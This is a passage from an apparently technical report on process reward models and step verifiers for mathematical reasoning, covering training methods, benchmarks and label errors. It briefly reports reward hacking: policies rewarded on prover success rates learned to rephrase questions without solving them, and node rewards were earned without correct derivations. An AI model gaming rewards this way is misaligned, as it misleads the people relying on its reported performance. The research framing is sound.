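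The mismatch probably does not threaten the main theorem. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has a checked proof, but mathematicians still have to review the paper's steps themselves.

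## Can step labels be avoided or replaced by another target?

Experts, rollouts, language-model judges and proof checkers can all label steps, but each has its own errors or costs. Some developers try to avoid these labels by training a model on final answers alone, or on no labels at all, and deriving step scores from it. Others reward the progress a step makes towards an answer instead of its correctness.

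### Step scores from a model trained on outcomes

An ordinary ORM is trained to score whole solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that an ORM built in a particular way also gives a score for every step, with no extra labelling. They call it an implicit PRM. It starts from two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed. Training changes the other so that, relative to the reference model, correct solutions become more probable and incorrect ones less probable. The score for a whole solution y is:

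r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the text, and β is a scaling constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. Training requires only a label for each solution showing whether it reached the right answer.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which can be split at the step boundaries. The score for step t is therefore:

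rₜ = β log [ π(step t | problem and earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | problem and earlier steps) ]

Suppose the reference model gives a solution's first step a probability of 0.02 and the trained model gives it 0.06. The step scores 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. If the second step's probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02, respectively, it scores 0.05 × log 0.2, or about −0.080, and the running total falls below zero.

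Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step t, written qₜ, has another meaning:

qₜ = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution, so the running total is an average of the final scores, weighted towards the high ones. For example, if two equally likely endings score 0.1 and −0.1, the ordinary average is 0, the maximum is 0.1 and the formula gives about 0.066. Yuan and colleagues compare the ordinary average to soft Monte Carlo labels and the maximum to hard labels. They expect soft labels to be too low on hard problems and hard labels to be too high, and argue that a value in between could be more accurate than either.

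The theorem shows that the step scores are consistent with the model's own scores for complete solutions, but not that either kind of score is accurate. The term exp(r(y)/β) is π(y)/π_ref(y), and averaging this ratio over the reference model's endings gives the same ratio for the text written so far. This is true of any two language models, even untrained ones.

The score is not a probability of being correct either, because the running total starts at zero for every problem, however hard. In the example, 0.055 means only that the trained model assigns the step three times the probability that the reference model does. A positive score suggests that similar steps were more common in correct solutions, but a harmless habit of wording could also be more common in them.

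To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained models on 33,000 mathematical problems with eight solutions each. They then used these models to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems. The solutions came from three different models, and the table gives the average accuracy.

| How the solutions were scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, by the probability it gives each step | 45.8% |
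| PRM trained with Math-Shepherd's rollout method | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, trained on individual solutions | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd's method took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and PRM training as the implicit PRM trained on individual solutions. However, that implicit PRM did worse than majority voting unless the researchers combined the two. The untrained model's result shows that much of the ability to rank solutions was there before training.

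Further training on rollout-based step labels did not raise the average, which was 50.1% with them and 50.4% without. Yuan and colleagues caution that this does not show step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and another training method might have used them better. The tests counted only correct final answers, so they are weak evidence about how well the scores locate mistakes. PRIME, a later method, uses implicit scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

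### Training without any labels

In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues list a model's evaluation of its own reasoning as another substitute for step labels. In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues introduced an unsupervised PRM (uPRM) that relies on such evaluations and needs neither step labels nor final answers.

The method starts with a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers propose a location for the first error, put a plus sign after every step before it and a minus sign after the faulty step, and measure how probable the model finds these signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 after the three steps of a solution. The possible locations then score as follows:

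- Error in step 1: 0.10
- Error in step 2: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- Error in step 3: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11
- No error: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25

Step 2 is the most plausible location. To make these judgements more reliable, Gadetsky and colleagues put several solutions and their proposed labels into one prompt, so the earlier solutions serve as examples for the later ones. They use reinforcement learning to train a PRM to propose labels with a high joint score. This score can be misleadingly high when every solution has the same label, so they correct for this.

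The table compares uPRM's first-error F1 on ProcessBench with that of the same language model scoring one solution at a time.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The gain is large, but the baseline is weak because the model has to give a sign without first writing an analysis. uPRM averages about 48, compared with 56.5 for the smaller PRM that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K's human labels. uPRM may have benefited indirectly from human labels, because its training solutions came from PRM800K, and OpenAI had selected many of those solutions with a PRM trained on human labels.

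uPRM did as well as supervised PRMs at choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over three benchmarks, all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. uPRM and one version of the implicit PRM scored 60.1%, and a PRM trained on human labels with the same setup as uPRM scored 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. But this test barely separates good error-finders from bad ones. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 60.6%, although the second is far better at finding errors.

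Verifiers can help more when the policy is weak. For Llama 3.2 1B, average accuracy rose from 14.6% with one candidate to 31.7% when uPRM selected from 256, and the best search method beat majority voting by 6.9 percentage points.

Nothing in uPRM's training compares its labels with the truth. If the scoring model consistently accepts a certain kind of false step, the PRM will learn to accept it too.

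### Adding outcomes to a few step labels

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, keep some step labels and add a larger number of outcome labels. Their PRM estimates whether the reasoning contains an unresolved error. For each step, it predicts a "break" probability, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a "repair" probability, that the step fixes or replaces an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is sound is then updated:

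sound after = sound before × (1 − break) + (1 − sound before) × repair

Suppose the probability that the reasoning is sound is 0.95 before the solver makes a mistake, and the faulty step has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.1. The probability then falls to 0.10. If the solver's next step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the probability rises to about 0.82. Because the probability can rise again after a mistake, this approach suits traces in which a solver backtracks.

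Outcome labels give a training target for the probability after the last step. That probability depends on every earlier step that broke or repaired the reasoning, so outcome labels can also help train the scores for unlabelled steps. Gan and colleagues used step labels from 20% of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one.

The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method. The best-of-N and beam search results show how often the PRM led to a correct answer. In beam search, the PRM repeatedly selects which unfinished solutions to continue. The last column gives the accuracy of a policy after reinforcement learning with the PRM.

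| Version | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both, but no repairs allowed | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Both, full method | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

When trained only on outcome labels, the PRM chose among finished solutions almost as well as the full version did, but it scored 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench. Gan and colleagues conclude that step annotations remain important for judging reasoning in detail. Removing the outcome labels instead lowered the ProcessBench score by 7.5 points, so the two kinds of label worked much better together than separately. In reinforcement learning, using a PRM trained on either kind alone gave worse results than ordinary training on final answers, which reached 63.0%.

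The researchers also tested whether the PRM learns about earlier steps from outcomes. They kept the update formula but stopped the outcome labels from changing the earlier break and repair predictions during training. The ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 61.8, which suggests that outcomes help the PRM locate errors when some step labels are also available.

These outcome labels were cleaner than those from ordinary answer checks, because a language-model judge had filtered them to reduce cases where unsound reasoning led to a right answer. The 56.2 for outcome labels alone may therefore overstate what answer checks can achieve on their own.

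### Rewarding results that correct solutions share

In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) use correct solutions to find intermediate results worth rewarding. For each problem with a known answer, they collect up to five correct solutions from several models. GPT-5.2 identifies the claims (called consensus nodes) that recur across the solutions and rewrites each claim in several forms. The dataset contains 5,577 problems with an average of 6.8 nodes each.

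During training, a program uses text-matching rules to check how many of a problem's nodes appear in a new solution. The simplest reward combines this share with the final answer:

reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of nodes reached

Suppose the nodes for the cosine problem were cos 568° = cos 208° and cos 208° = cos 152°. With α = 0.5, a solver who reaches the first node and then goes wrong earns 0.25 instead of 0. But a solver who correctly writes cos 568° = cos (720° − 568°) = cos 152°, without mentioning 208°, would earn only 0.5 if the matching rules credited neither node. Yan and colleagues also test a rule that avoids this penalty by giving full reward for any right answer and using the nodes only when the answer is wrong.

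A third version rewards only nodes at first and only final answers later. Added to DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards final answers, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 66.6%. The results with GRPO, a related method, were less consistent. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4% on MATH-500 but fell from 92.1% to 83.0% on GSM8K.

A solver can reach a node without deriving it correctly, since the program only checks whether the claim appears in the text. When Yan and colleagues rewarded nodes alone (α = 0), the 4-billion-parameter model reached 79.8% of the nodes on their test set, but only 65.0% of its answers were right. With answer rewards alone, it reached 77.4% of the nodes, and 84.1% of its answers were right.

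The choice of nodes depends on judgement. In a small comparison with human choices, GPT-5.2 marked 90.5% of the nodes that people had chosen, but overall agreement was 62.2%. Yan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the model marking finer steps than people did.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject correctness as the main target. They argue that step rewards should help a policy find right answers, which may require trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps. They reward progress, the change a step makes in a policy's success rate, which is similar to the information gain in PRInTS. They measure this change with a second policy, called the prover, rather than with the base policy, which is the one being improved.

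Measuring progress, the change in success rate from before a step to after it, separates the step's effect from how good the position already was. Suppose one step lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. A search that ranks steps by the success rate afterwards puts the first step higher, even though it did harm. Ranking by progress puts the second step higher (+0.20 against −0.05). Setlur and colleagues use both measures, because a promising position is also worth continuing.

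If a prover succeeds 90% of the time both before and after a solver restates the problem, a reward based on the change in success rate gives this correct but unhelpful step 0, whereas a reward based on the success rate itself would give it 0.90. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on the success rates of strong provers, the policies learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

The prover must be able to build on a good step without easily recovering from a bad one. A simple way to make a stronger prover is to give the base policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the base policy's success rate is Q, this prover's rate is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The table shows the difference between the prover's success rates after a good and a bad step, for a weak and a strong base policy.

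| Base policy's success after a good and a bad step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Strong: 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the weak policy, extra attempts at first make the difference between the steps clearer, but with 128 attempts the prover usually succeeds from either step, which hides the difference. For the strong policy, 32 attempts are enough to hide it. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2B model, provers with K = 4 attempts worked better for search than those with K = 2 or K = 32. A prover also does not have to be stronger than the base policy, since Gemma 27B gained more from a 9B prover than from a 27B one.

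Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the base policy. The bound rises when the prover's progress values vary more across the steps the base policy might take, and falls when the prover and the base policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. The proof assumes exact success rates for every state and step, a separate adjustable probability for each choice, and a small learning rate. Real training meets neither of the first two conditions, so the theorem is mainly a guide to choosing a prover.

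If the prover is the base policy, the progress reward adds no information in reinforcement learning. Standard training already compares each step's expected outcome with the average outcome from the same position, so the reward changes only the size of the update.

Setlur and colleagues train a model to predict progress, since running the prover at every step would take a lot of computation. On MATH problems, search guided by this model was 8% to 10% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM. Part of that gain comes from searching step by step, since the model's gain over the ORM was about 4% when they used it only to choose among finished solutions for Gemma 9B. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over an ORM and reached the ORM's accuracy with about a sixth of the training data.

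A step can earn a high progress reward even when its reasoning is wrong. For example, a solver might claim that cosine is symmetric about 90° and therefore cos 208° = cos 152°. The symmetry claim is false, but the equation is true and nearly finishes the problem, so the step could earn a high reward.

### How far back can a final answer teach?

Every method that learns from outcomes depends on final answers carrying some information about earlier steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves a limit on this information. It models reasoning as a chain of states that record the mathematical content of the solution, and assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. It also assumes that at most a fraction η < 1 of the difference between sound and faulty earlier work survives each further step, because a solver can recover from a mistake or spoil a good start.

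Suppose a learner has to decide from final outcomes whether step t of an H-step solution was sound or faulty, and that everything after it works the same way in both cases. The number of outcomes needed is at least:

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / ( η^(H−t) × Δ² )

Here Δ² measures how different the two cases are right after step t, and ε is the total error allowed. The bound applies when the remaining difference, η^(H−t) × Δ², is at most 1.

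With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, and ignoring the factor for ε, judging a step 20 steps before the end takes at least 82 outcomes. Judging a step 100 steps before the end takes at least about 376,000. If η is 0.7, even a step 20 steps before the end requires at least about 12,500. With a million outcomes, a learner could judge steps at most about 110 steps from the end when η is 0.9, and about 32 when η is 0.7. Emadi calls this maximum distance the critical horizon.

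A developer can overcome this limit without labeling every step by adding reliable checks partway through a solution. Each check lets the model learn the earlier steps from a nearer outcome. With a critical horizon of 32, a 100-step solution needs at least three intermediate checks, and Emadi shows that even spacing is best when every step degrades the signal equally.

Emadi reports that Jia and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable result for outcome labels. They find that outcome and process supervision are "polynomially equivalent" in standard reinforcement learning settings, meaning that the difference in how much data they need grows only polynomially. The result requires bounded concentrability, a limit on how much more often a target policy reaches a given situation than the training data does.

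The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Emadi points out that concentrability grows exponentially with the number of steps in his setting. For example, if a better policy is twice as likely as the current one to choose the right move at each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to get all 20 right. An algorithm whose data needs grow polynomially with concentrability could therefore still need an impractical amount of data. If the current policy already solves a problem fairly often, its own attempts provide much better coverage.

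Neither result by itself shows whether a given language model needs step labels. If a mistake always makes the answer wrong and the solver never makes a second one, the signal need not fade. Emadi's bound also limits only what a model can learn from outcome labels, and a pretrained model already has mathematical knowledge from other sources. Uesato and colleagues' ORM, for example, agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

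### Finding answers, assigning credit and certifying reasoning

Developers often do not need step labels to find answers. Implicit PRMs and uPRM select solutions about as well as several supervised PRMs, and Gan and colleagues reached nearly their full best-of-N accuracy with outcome labels alone. Majority voting may be enough when the policy is strong.

Progress is a more natural target than correctness for assigning credit in reinforcement learning, because it gives no credit for restating the problem but some for a useful step in a failed attempt. Its usefulness depends on having a suitable prover and known answers to train with. Consensus nodes also give partial credit to failed attempts, but it is safer to use them to supplement the final answer than to replace it.

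Certifying reasoning requires evidence that its steps are correct. Final outcomes, progress towards an answer and a model's own judgement do not reliably provide that evidence. A developer may be able to train a verifier with few or no step labels, but still needs trustworthy labels on at least a test set to find out which false steps the verifier accepts.

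## How can one tell whether a step verifier is reliable?

A developer can test a step verifier by measuring how often it picks a solution with the right answer from several candidates, or how often it finds the mistakes experts have marked. Most early work on process reward models used the first test, called best-of-N, because it needs only an answer key. The second test needs step labels, and any errors in those labels distort the result.

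### Why best-of-N can mislead

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an olympiad problem, and only one reaches the right answer, but through a false step. A perfect step verifier would reject all eight and have no basis for favoring that one. A verifier that missed the false step but rated the answer as plausible would select that solution and be credited with a correct choice. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step.

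Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from different sources. The PRM trained on rollout labels was the worst at locating errors, and the one trained on human labels was the best. Yet when the PRMs chose among eight solutions, the one trained on rollout labels did about one percentage point better than the one trained on human labels. Majority voting beat both, with an average of 66.2% over seven benchmarks. A better verifier could have reached up to 74.7%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right. The one-point difference is too small to show that rollout labels are better for selection, but it does show that a large difference in error-finding can have little effect on best-of-N results.

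The table compares more of the verifiers the researchers tested. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an ORM, and they had it locate errors by scoring each partial solution separately.

| Verifier | Best-of-8 accuracy | First-error F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 64.2% | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (ORM) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
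| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The ORM chose solutions almost as well as the PRM of the same size, though its F1 was half as high. The two Qwen PRMs beat majority voting, so a verifier can be good at both choosing solutions and finding errors. But a developer who saw only the best-of-8 column could not tell which of the last two verifiers finds errors.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step each PRM scored lowest. That lowest score largely determines a solution's rank under both the minimum and the product rule. For four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, compared with about 14% expected by chance in a seven-step solution. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were partly working as ORMs.

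Zhang and colleagues blame developers' habit of optimising PRMs for best-of-N. For PRMs trained on rollouts, the labels are another likely cause. No steps remain to be generated after the last one, so its label records only whether the answer is right. This would also explain why rollout-trained PRMs selected solutions best when the researchers used only the last step's score, while PRMs trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

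A more revealing test uses only the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a mistake but reach the right answer, since checking the answer cannot help there. Math-Shepherd's PRM located the mistake in 73 of them (14%), the PRM trained on PRM800K in 174 (33%) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 290 (56%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The gap between the last two PRMs is wider than in the published averages (38.2% and 53.9%), which give the seven grade-school solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH.

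### Errors in frontier models' proofs

A verifier that does well on ProcessBench may not do well on harder material. Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025, tests verifiers on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of the time. The 200 solutions cover 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a verifier usually cannot rely on answers from its training data.

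Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a first-error F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. ProcessBench's easy problems explain little of the drop, because the same PRM scored 71.1 on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench. GPT-5 had the highest score on Hard2Verify, 69.7.

A random-guessing baseline of 50 is right only for yes-or-no questions. A verifier that flipped a coin to decide whether a solution was flawed, and then picked one of nine steps at random, would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues use the baseline of 50 when they describe the PRM's score of 37.3 as far below random guessing.

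The weakest verifiers accepted nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions averaged 49.4%. The two Hard2Verify figures imply that it passed about 98% of the flawless solutions and found the exact error in about 1% of the flawed ones. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. This failure would be hard to see from plain accuracy, since a verifier that approved every step would correctly judge 58% of them.

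Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in several ways. Its problems are harder, stronger models wrote its solutions, and its labels count steps with too little justification as incorrect, which a PRM may never have learned to do. The Qwen team also built ProcessBench and used it to choose training settings, such as how many rollouts must succeed before a step counts as correct, so we should expect some drop in score on a new benchmark.

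A verifier's score also depends on how the task is worded, so a published score applies to a model with a particular prompt. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to label every step and took the first rejected step as the answer, first-error F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 69.7 to 75.7 for GPT-5, but fell from 45.2 to 33.6 for Seed-OSS-36B.

These scores show how well verifiers performed in autumn 2025. The models' developers have since released stronger ones, and current models may do much better.

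### Longer reasoning or more votes

Giving a verifier more time to reason improved its labels. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high, the F1 for labelling every step rose for two open models from OpenAI, from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms.

Pandit and colleagues then tried to reach the same level by voting. They sampled 32 low-effort judgements per solution from gpt-oss-20B and took majority votes over sets of 4 to 16. The votes were hardly better than a single judgement. They suggest that a verifier has to work through the steps in order, so several low-effort judgements cannot replace one careful judgement.

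A simpler explanation is that a majority vote cannot catch errors that most of the hurried readings miss. The experiment does not show that repeated checking is useless, because it did not test DeepSeek's rule of rejecting a solution when any reading finds a confirmed flaw.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models label their own solutions. On nearly all problems, the model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, so a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

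The comparison favours checking, however. Let s be the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps the verifier accepts, and c the share of wrong steps it catches. The share of labels it gets right is then:

v = s × a + (1 − s) × c

A verifier that approves everything has a = 1 and c = 0, so v = s. Its labeling accuracy equals the model's solving accuracy even though it checks nothing, and any useful skill at checking would raise its accuracy above that level.

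Claude Sonnet 4's overall Hard2Verify scores, for example, imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps and caught about 44% of the wrong ones. A little over half of the steps it wrote itself were correct. If s is 0.5 and it judges its own solutions at the same rates, it labels about 71% of the steps correctly but still misses more than half of the mistakes. Hard2Verify's strict grading of the steps after a mistake also makes labelling easier.

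Hard2Verify also reports results that are more directly relevant to the claim. GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 for judging whether whole solutions were correct, so it could usually tell good proofs from bad ones. But models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better verifiers, and Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of the two stronger models. The claim matters most for oversight when the verifier is weaker than the model it checks, and the evidence in that case is discouraging.

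The same data provide a small test of whether models are worse at catching their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in other models', but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may simply have been harder to see. Gemini did somewhat favour its own correct steps, accepting 93% of them and 85% of GPT-5's.

### Other tests of error-finding

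Some benchmarks insert errors into correct solutions instead of collecting natural ones. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter solutions that PRM800K's labellers had marked as fully correct. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. The cases cover eight kinds of error and include one set of correct alternative solutions. Because the researchers chose each error, they can show which kinds a verifier misses.

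Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 out of 100 overall, with 78.6 on false statements made with confidence but only 50.4 on redundant steps. Many redundant steps are true, so a PRM that learned to accept true steps loses marks because the test defines correctness differently. The best model, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8, and people scored 83.8. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, so faulty test cases may explain part of the gap between people and a perfect score.

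Newer benchmarks extend these tests to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, again with the first error marked. PRMs tended to overlook errors, while general language models tended to report errors that were not there. On Hard2Verify, by contrast, the weaker language models accepted almost everything. A verifier's tendency to miss errors or report false ones can evidently change with the material, so a user needs to know its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions separately, as well as its F1.

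When the LSR-Ben annotators disagreed, they saw one another's labels and reasons and could revise their own in two rounds. All three then agreed on 72% to 92% of the solutions, depending on the subject. These figures look better than ProcessBench's, but they measure agreement after discussion. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, starts with labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. Examples then get different kinds of human review depending on whether the two models' labels match. Its developers chose models from different companies to reduce shared errors, but a verifier related to either model could still benefit from any mistakes that reviewers miss.

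### Newer verifiers, with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested more recent verifiers on physics in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026). They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 237 solutions to hard questions. Of these, 107 contained an error, including 24 that still reached the right answer. The table shows how five of the eight verifiers did without seeing the reference answer. A verifier gets credit for flagging a flawed solution even if it points to the wrong step.

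| Verifier | Flawed solutions flagged | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| Kimi K3, with low reasoning effort | 38.9% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% |

On average, the eight verifiers identified the exact first error in only 26.1% of the flawed solutions. This average includes several weak models, so it understates what the best ones can do.

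Giving verifiers the correct answer made them look much better, raising their average accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6% when flawed and flawless solutions were weighted equally. But the share of errors they located rose only to 37.9%, and they became no better at detecting errors in solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a program that only compared final answers would score 88.8% on the same accuracy measure. It would flag all 83 wrong-answer solutions and pass all 130 flawless ones, but miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

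They then told the verifiers that a solution's own wrong answer was correct. The verifiers' flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 19% of these solutions, down from 83% when it saw no answer. A wrong answer key can therefore make a strong verifier miss errors, and wrong keys are not rare. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

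### How label errors limit a perfect score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 solutions labelled flawed and 100 labelled flawless. In 10 of the first group, the marked step is not the first error, and 4 of the second group contain an error that the annotators missed. A verifier that is always right would match 90% of the labels in the first group and 96% in the second, for an F1 (the harmonic mean of the two) of 92.9.

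Suppose that two neighbouring steps are equally defensible as the first error in another 30 flawed solutions. The perfect verifier picks the labelled step half the time, so it is marked wrong on 15 more solutions. This lowers its accuracy on flawed solutions to 75% and its F1 to 84.2. Another verifier that scored 90 on this benchmark would have learned the labellers' habits as well as the mathematics.

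*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, shows how to estimate such a ceiling. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3% of the test clips. A listener found 99.3% of the labels right for those clips and 93.5% for the disputed ones. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a detector that scored much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The estimate depends on one listener's judgement of 197 clips, and the listener had got three of them wrong.

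Applying the same method to ProcessBench requires assuming how accurate its labels are. About half of the flawed solutions in its Omni-MATH part needed a fourth or fifth expert. If labels that took three, four and five experts are right 98%, 90% and 75% of the time, about 90% of the labels on these flawed solutions are right overall. If 98% of the labels on flawless solutions are also right, a perfect verifier would have an F1 of about 94. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 82.4 on this part in early 2025, so under these assumptions about a third of its shortfall from 100 would come from the labels.

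The physics test gives some direct evidence that disputed labels lower scores. When its human annotators and a separate panel of models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. Without seeing the answer, verifiers located 26.1% of all errors, but 38.2% of those in the 19 solutions where the annotators and the panel both agreed with the final label. The labels for those 19 solutions are probably more reliable, but the errors may also be easier to spot.

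To allow for disputes over which step is wrong, Yeadon and colleagues also counted a flag on a neighbouring step as correct, and the verifiers' scores rose by 11 percentage points. The same flags placed at random would have gained nearly 14 points from this looser rule, so the rise does not show that the verifiers had narrowly missed the right step.

### Who has checked the labels?

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-annotation of ProcessBench or PRM800K, so the error rates of their labels are unknown. Errors in PRM800K can also affect work that relies on it. PRMBench starts from solutions that PRM800K labels fully correct, so an error that OpenAI's labellers missed becomes a "correct" step there. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats PRM800K's human labels as correct when it measures the accuracy of rollout labels. Lightman and colleagues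 also released PRM800K unfiltered, so anyone who uses the public version has to remove the quality-control labels and unfinished tasks first.

ProcessBench's rules may hide some mistakes in the reference answers, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the few solutions that experts had passed even though the final answer didn't match the reference. The experts had probably missed an error in some of these solutions, but in others the reference may have been wrong.

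Smaller checks elsewhere suggest that such errors can be common. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for software testing using rollout labels and reports a manual review of 450 step labels in 150 examples. The reviewers corrected 46 of the labels (10.2%). If the errors were independent, only about 72% of the three-step examples would have had no wrong label.

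*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit of database-query benchmarks. Two of the researchers independently checked each example that an automated agent flagged, partly by running test queries, then looked for similar errors in the same databases. They found 263 faulty examples in one benchmark and 76 in another. Most reasoning steps can't be tested this way, so an auditor of ProcessBench would have to rely on new experts.

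An audit should also separate wrong labels from ambiguous ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) did this for classification datasets by showing each suspect label to five people. It sorted the confirmed problems into four groups: a majority proposed a particular alternative label, a majority accepted both the original and the alternative, a majority accepted neither, or there was no majority. For step labels, the first group would need a correction, and the second would need a scoring rule that accepts either step.

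That project examined only labels that an algorithm had flagged. This finds errors efficiently, but estimating how many the algorithm missed requires a random sample. To estimate a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, auditors would have to relabel about 460 randomly chosen ProcessBench solutions, and more if they wanted a separate estimate for the solutions that had needed five experts.

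## What counts as a correct step outside mathematics?

A mathematical problem normally states its premises, allows only strict inference from them, and has an answer that a program can check. Problems in other fields may lack one or more of these features. A doctor has incomplete information about a patient, a lawyer argues from facts that the other side disputes, and a software agent often has several reasonable next actions. Someone labelling a step may therefore have to decide whether a source supports a claim, how much weight the evidence deserves, whether a professional judgement is acceptable, or whether an action was wise given what the agent knew.

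### A diagnosis in four steps

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has had sharp chest pain on breathing in since yesterday. Her heart rate is 105, and she had a cold last week. A model uses the Wells score, a checklist for estimating how likely a blood clot in the lung is. No other items on the checklist apply to her. The model writes:

1. A heart rate above 100 adds 1.5 points.
2. A clot is the most likely explanation for her symptoms, which adds 3 points.
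3. The total is 4.5, and a clot counts as "likely" above 4.
4. She should therefore have a CT scan now, without a blood test first.

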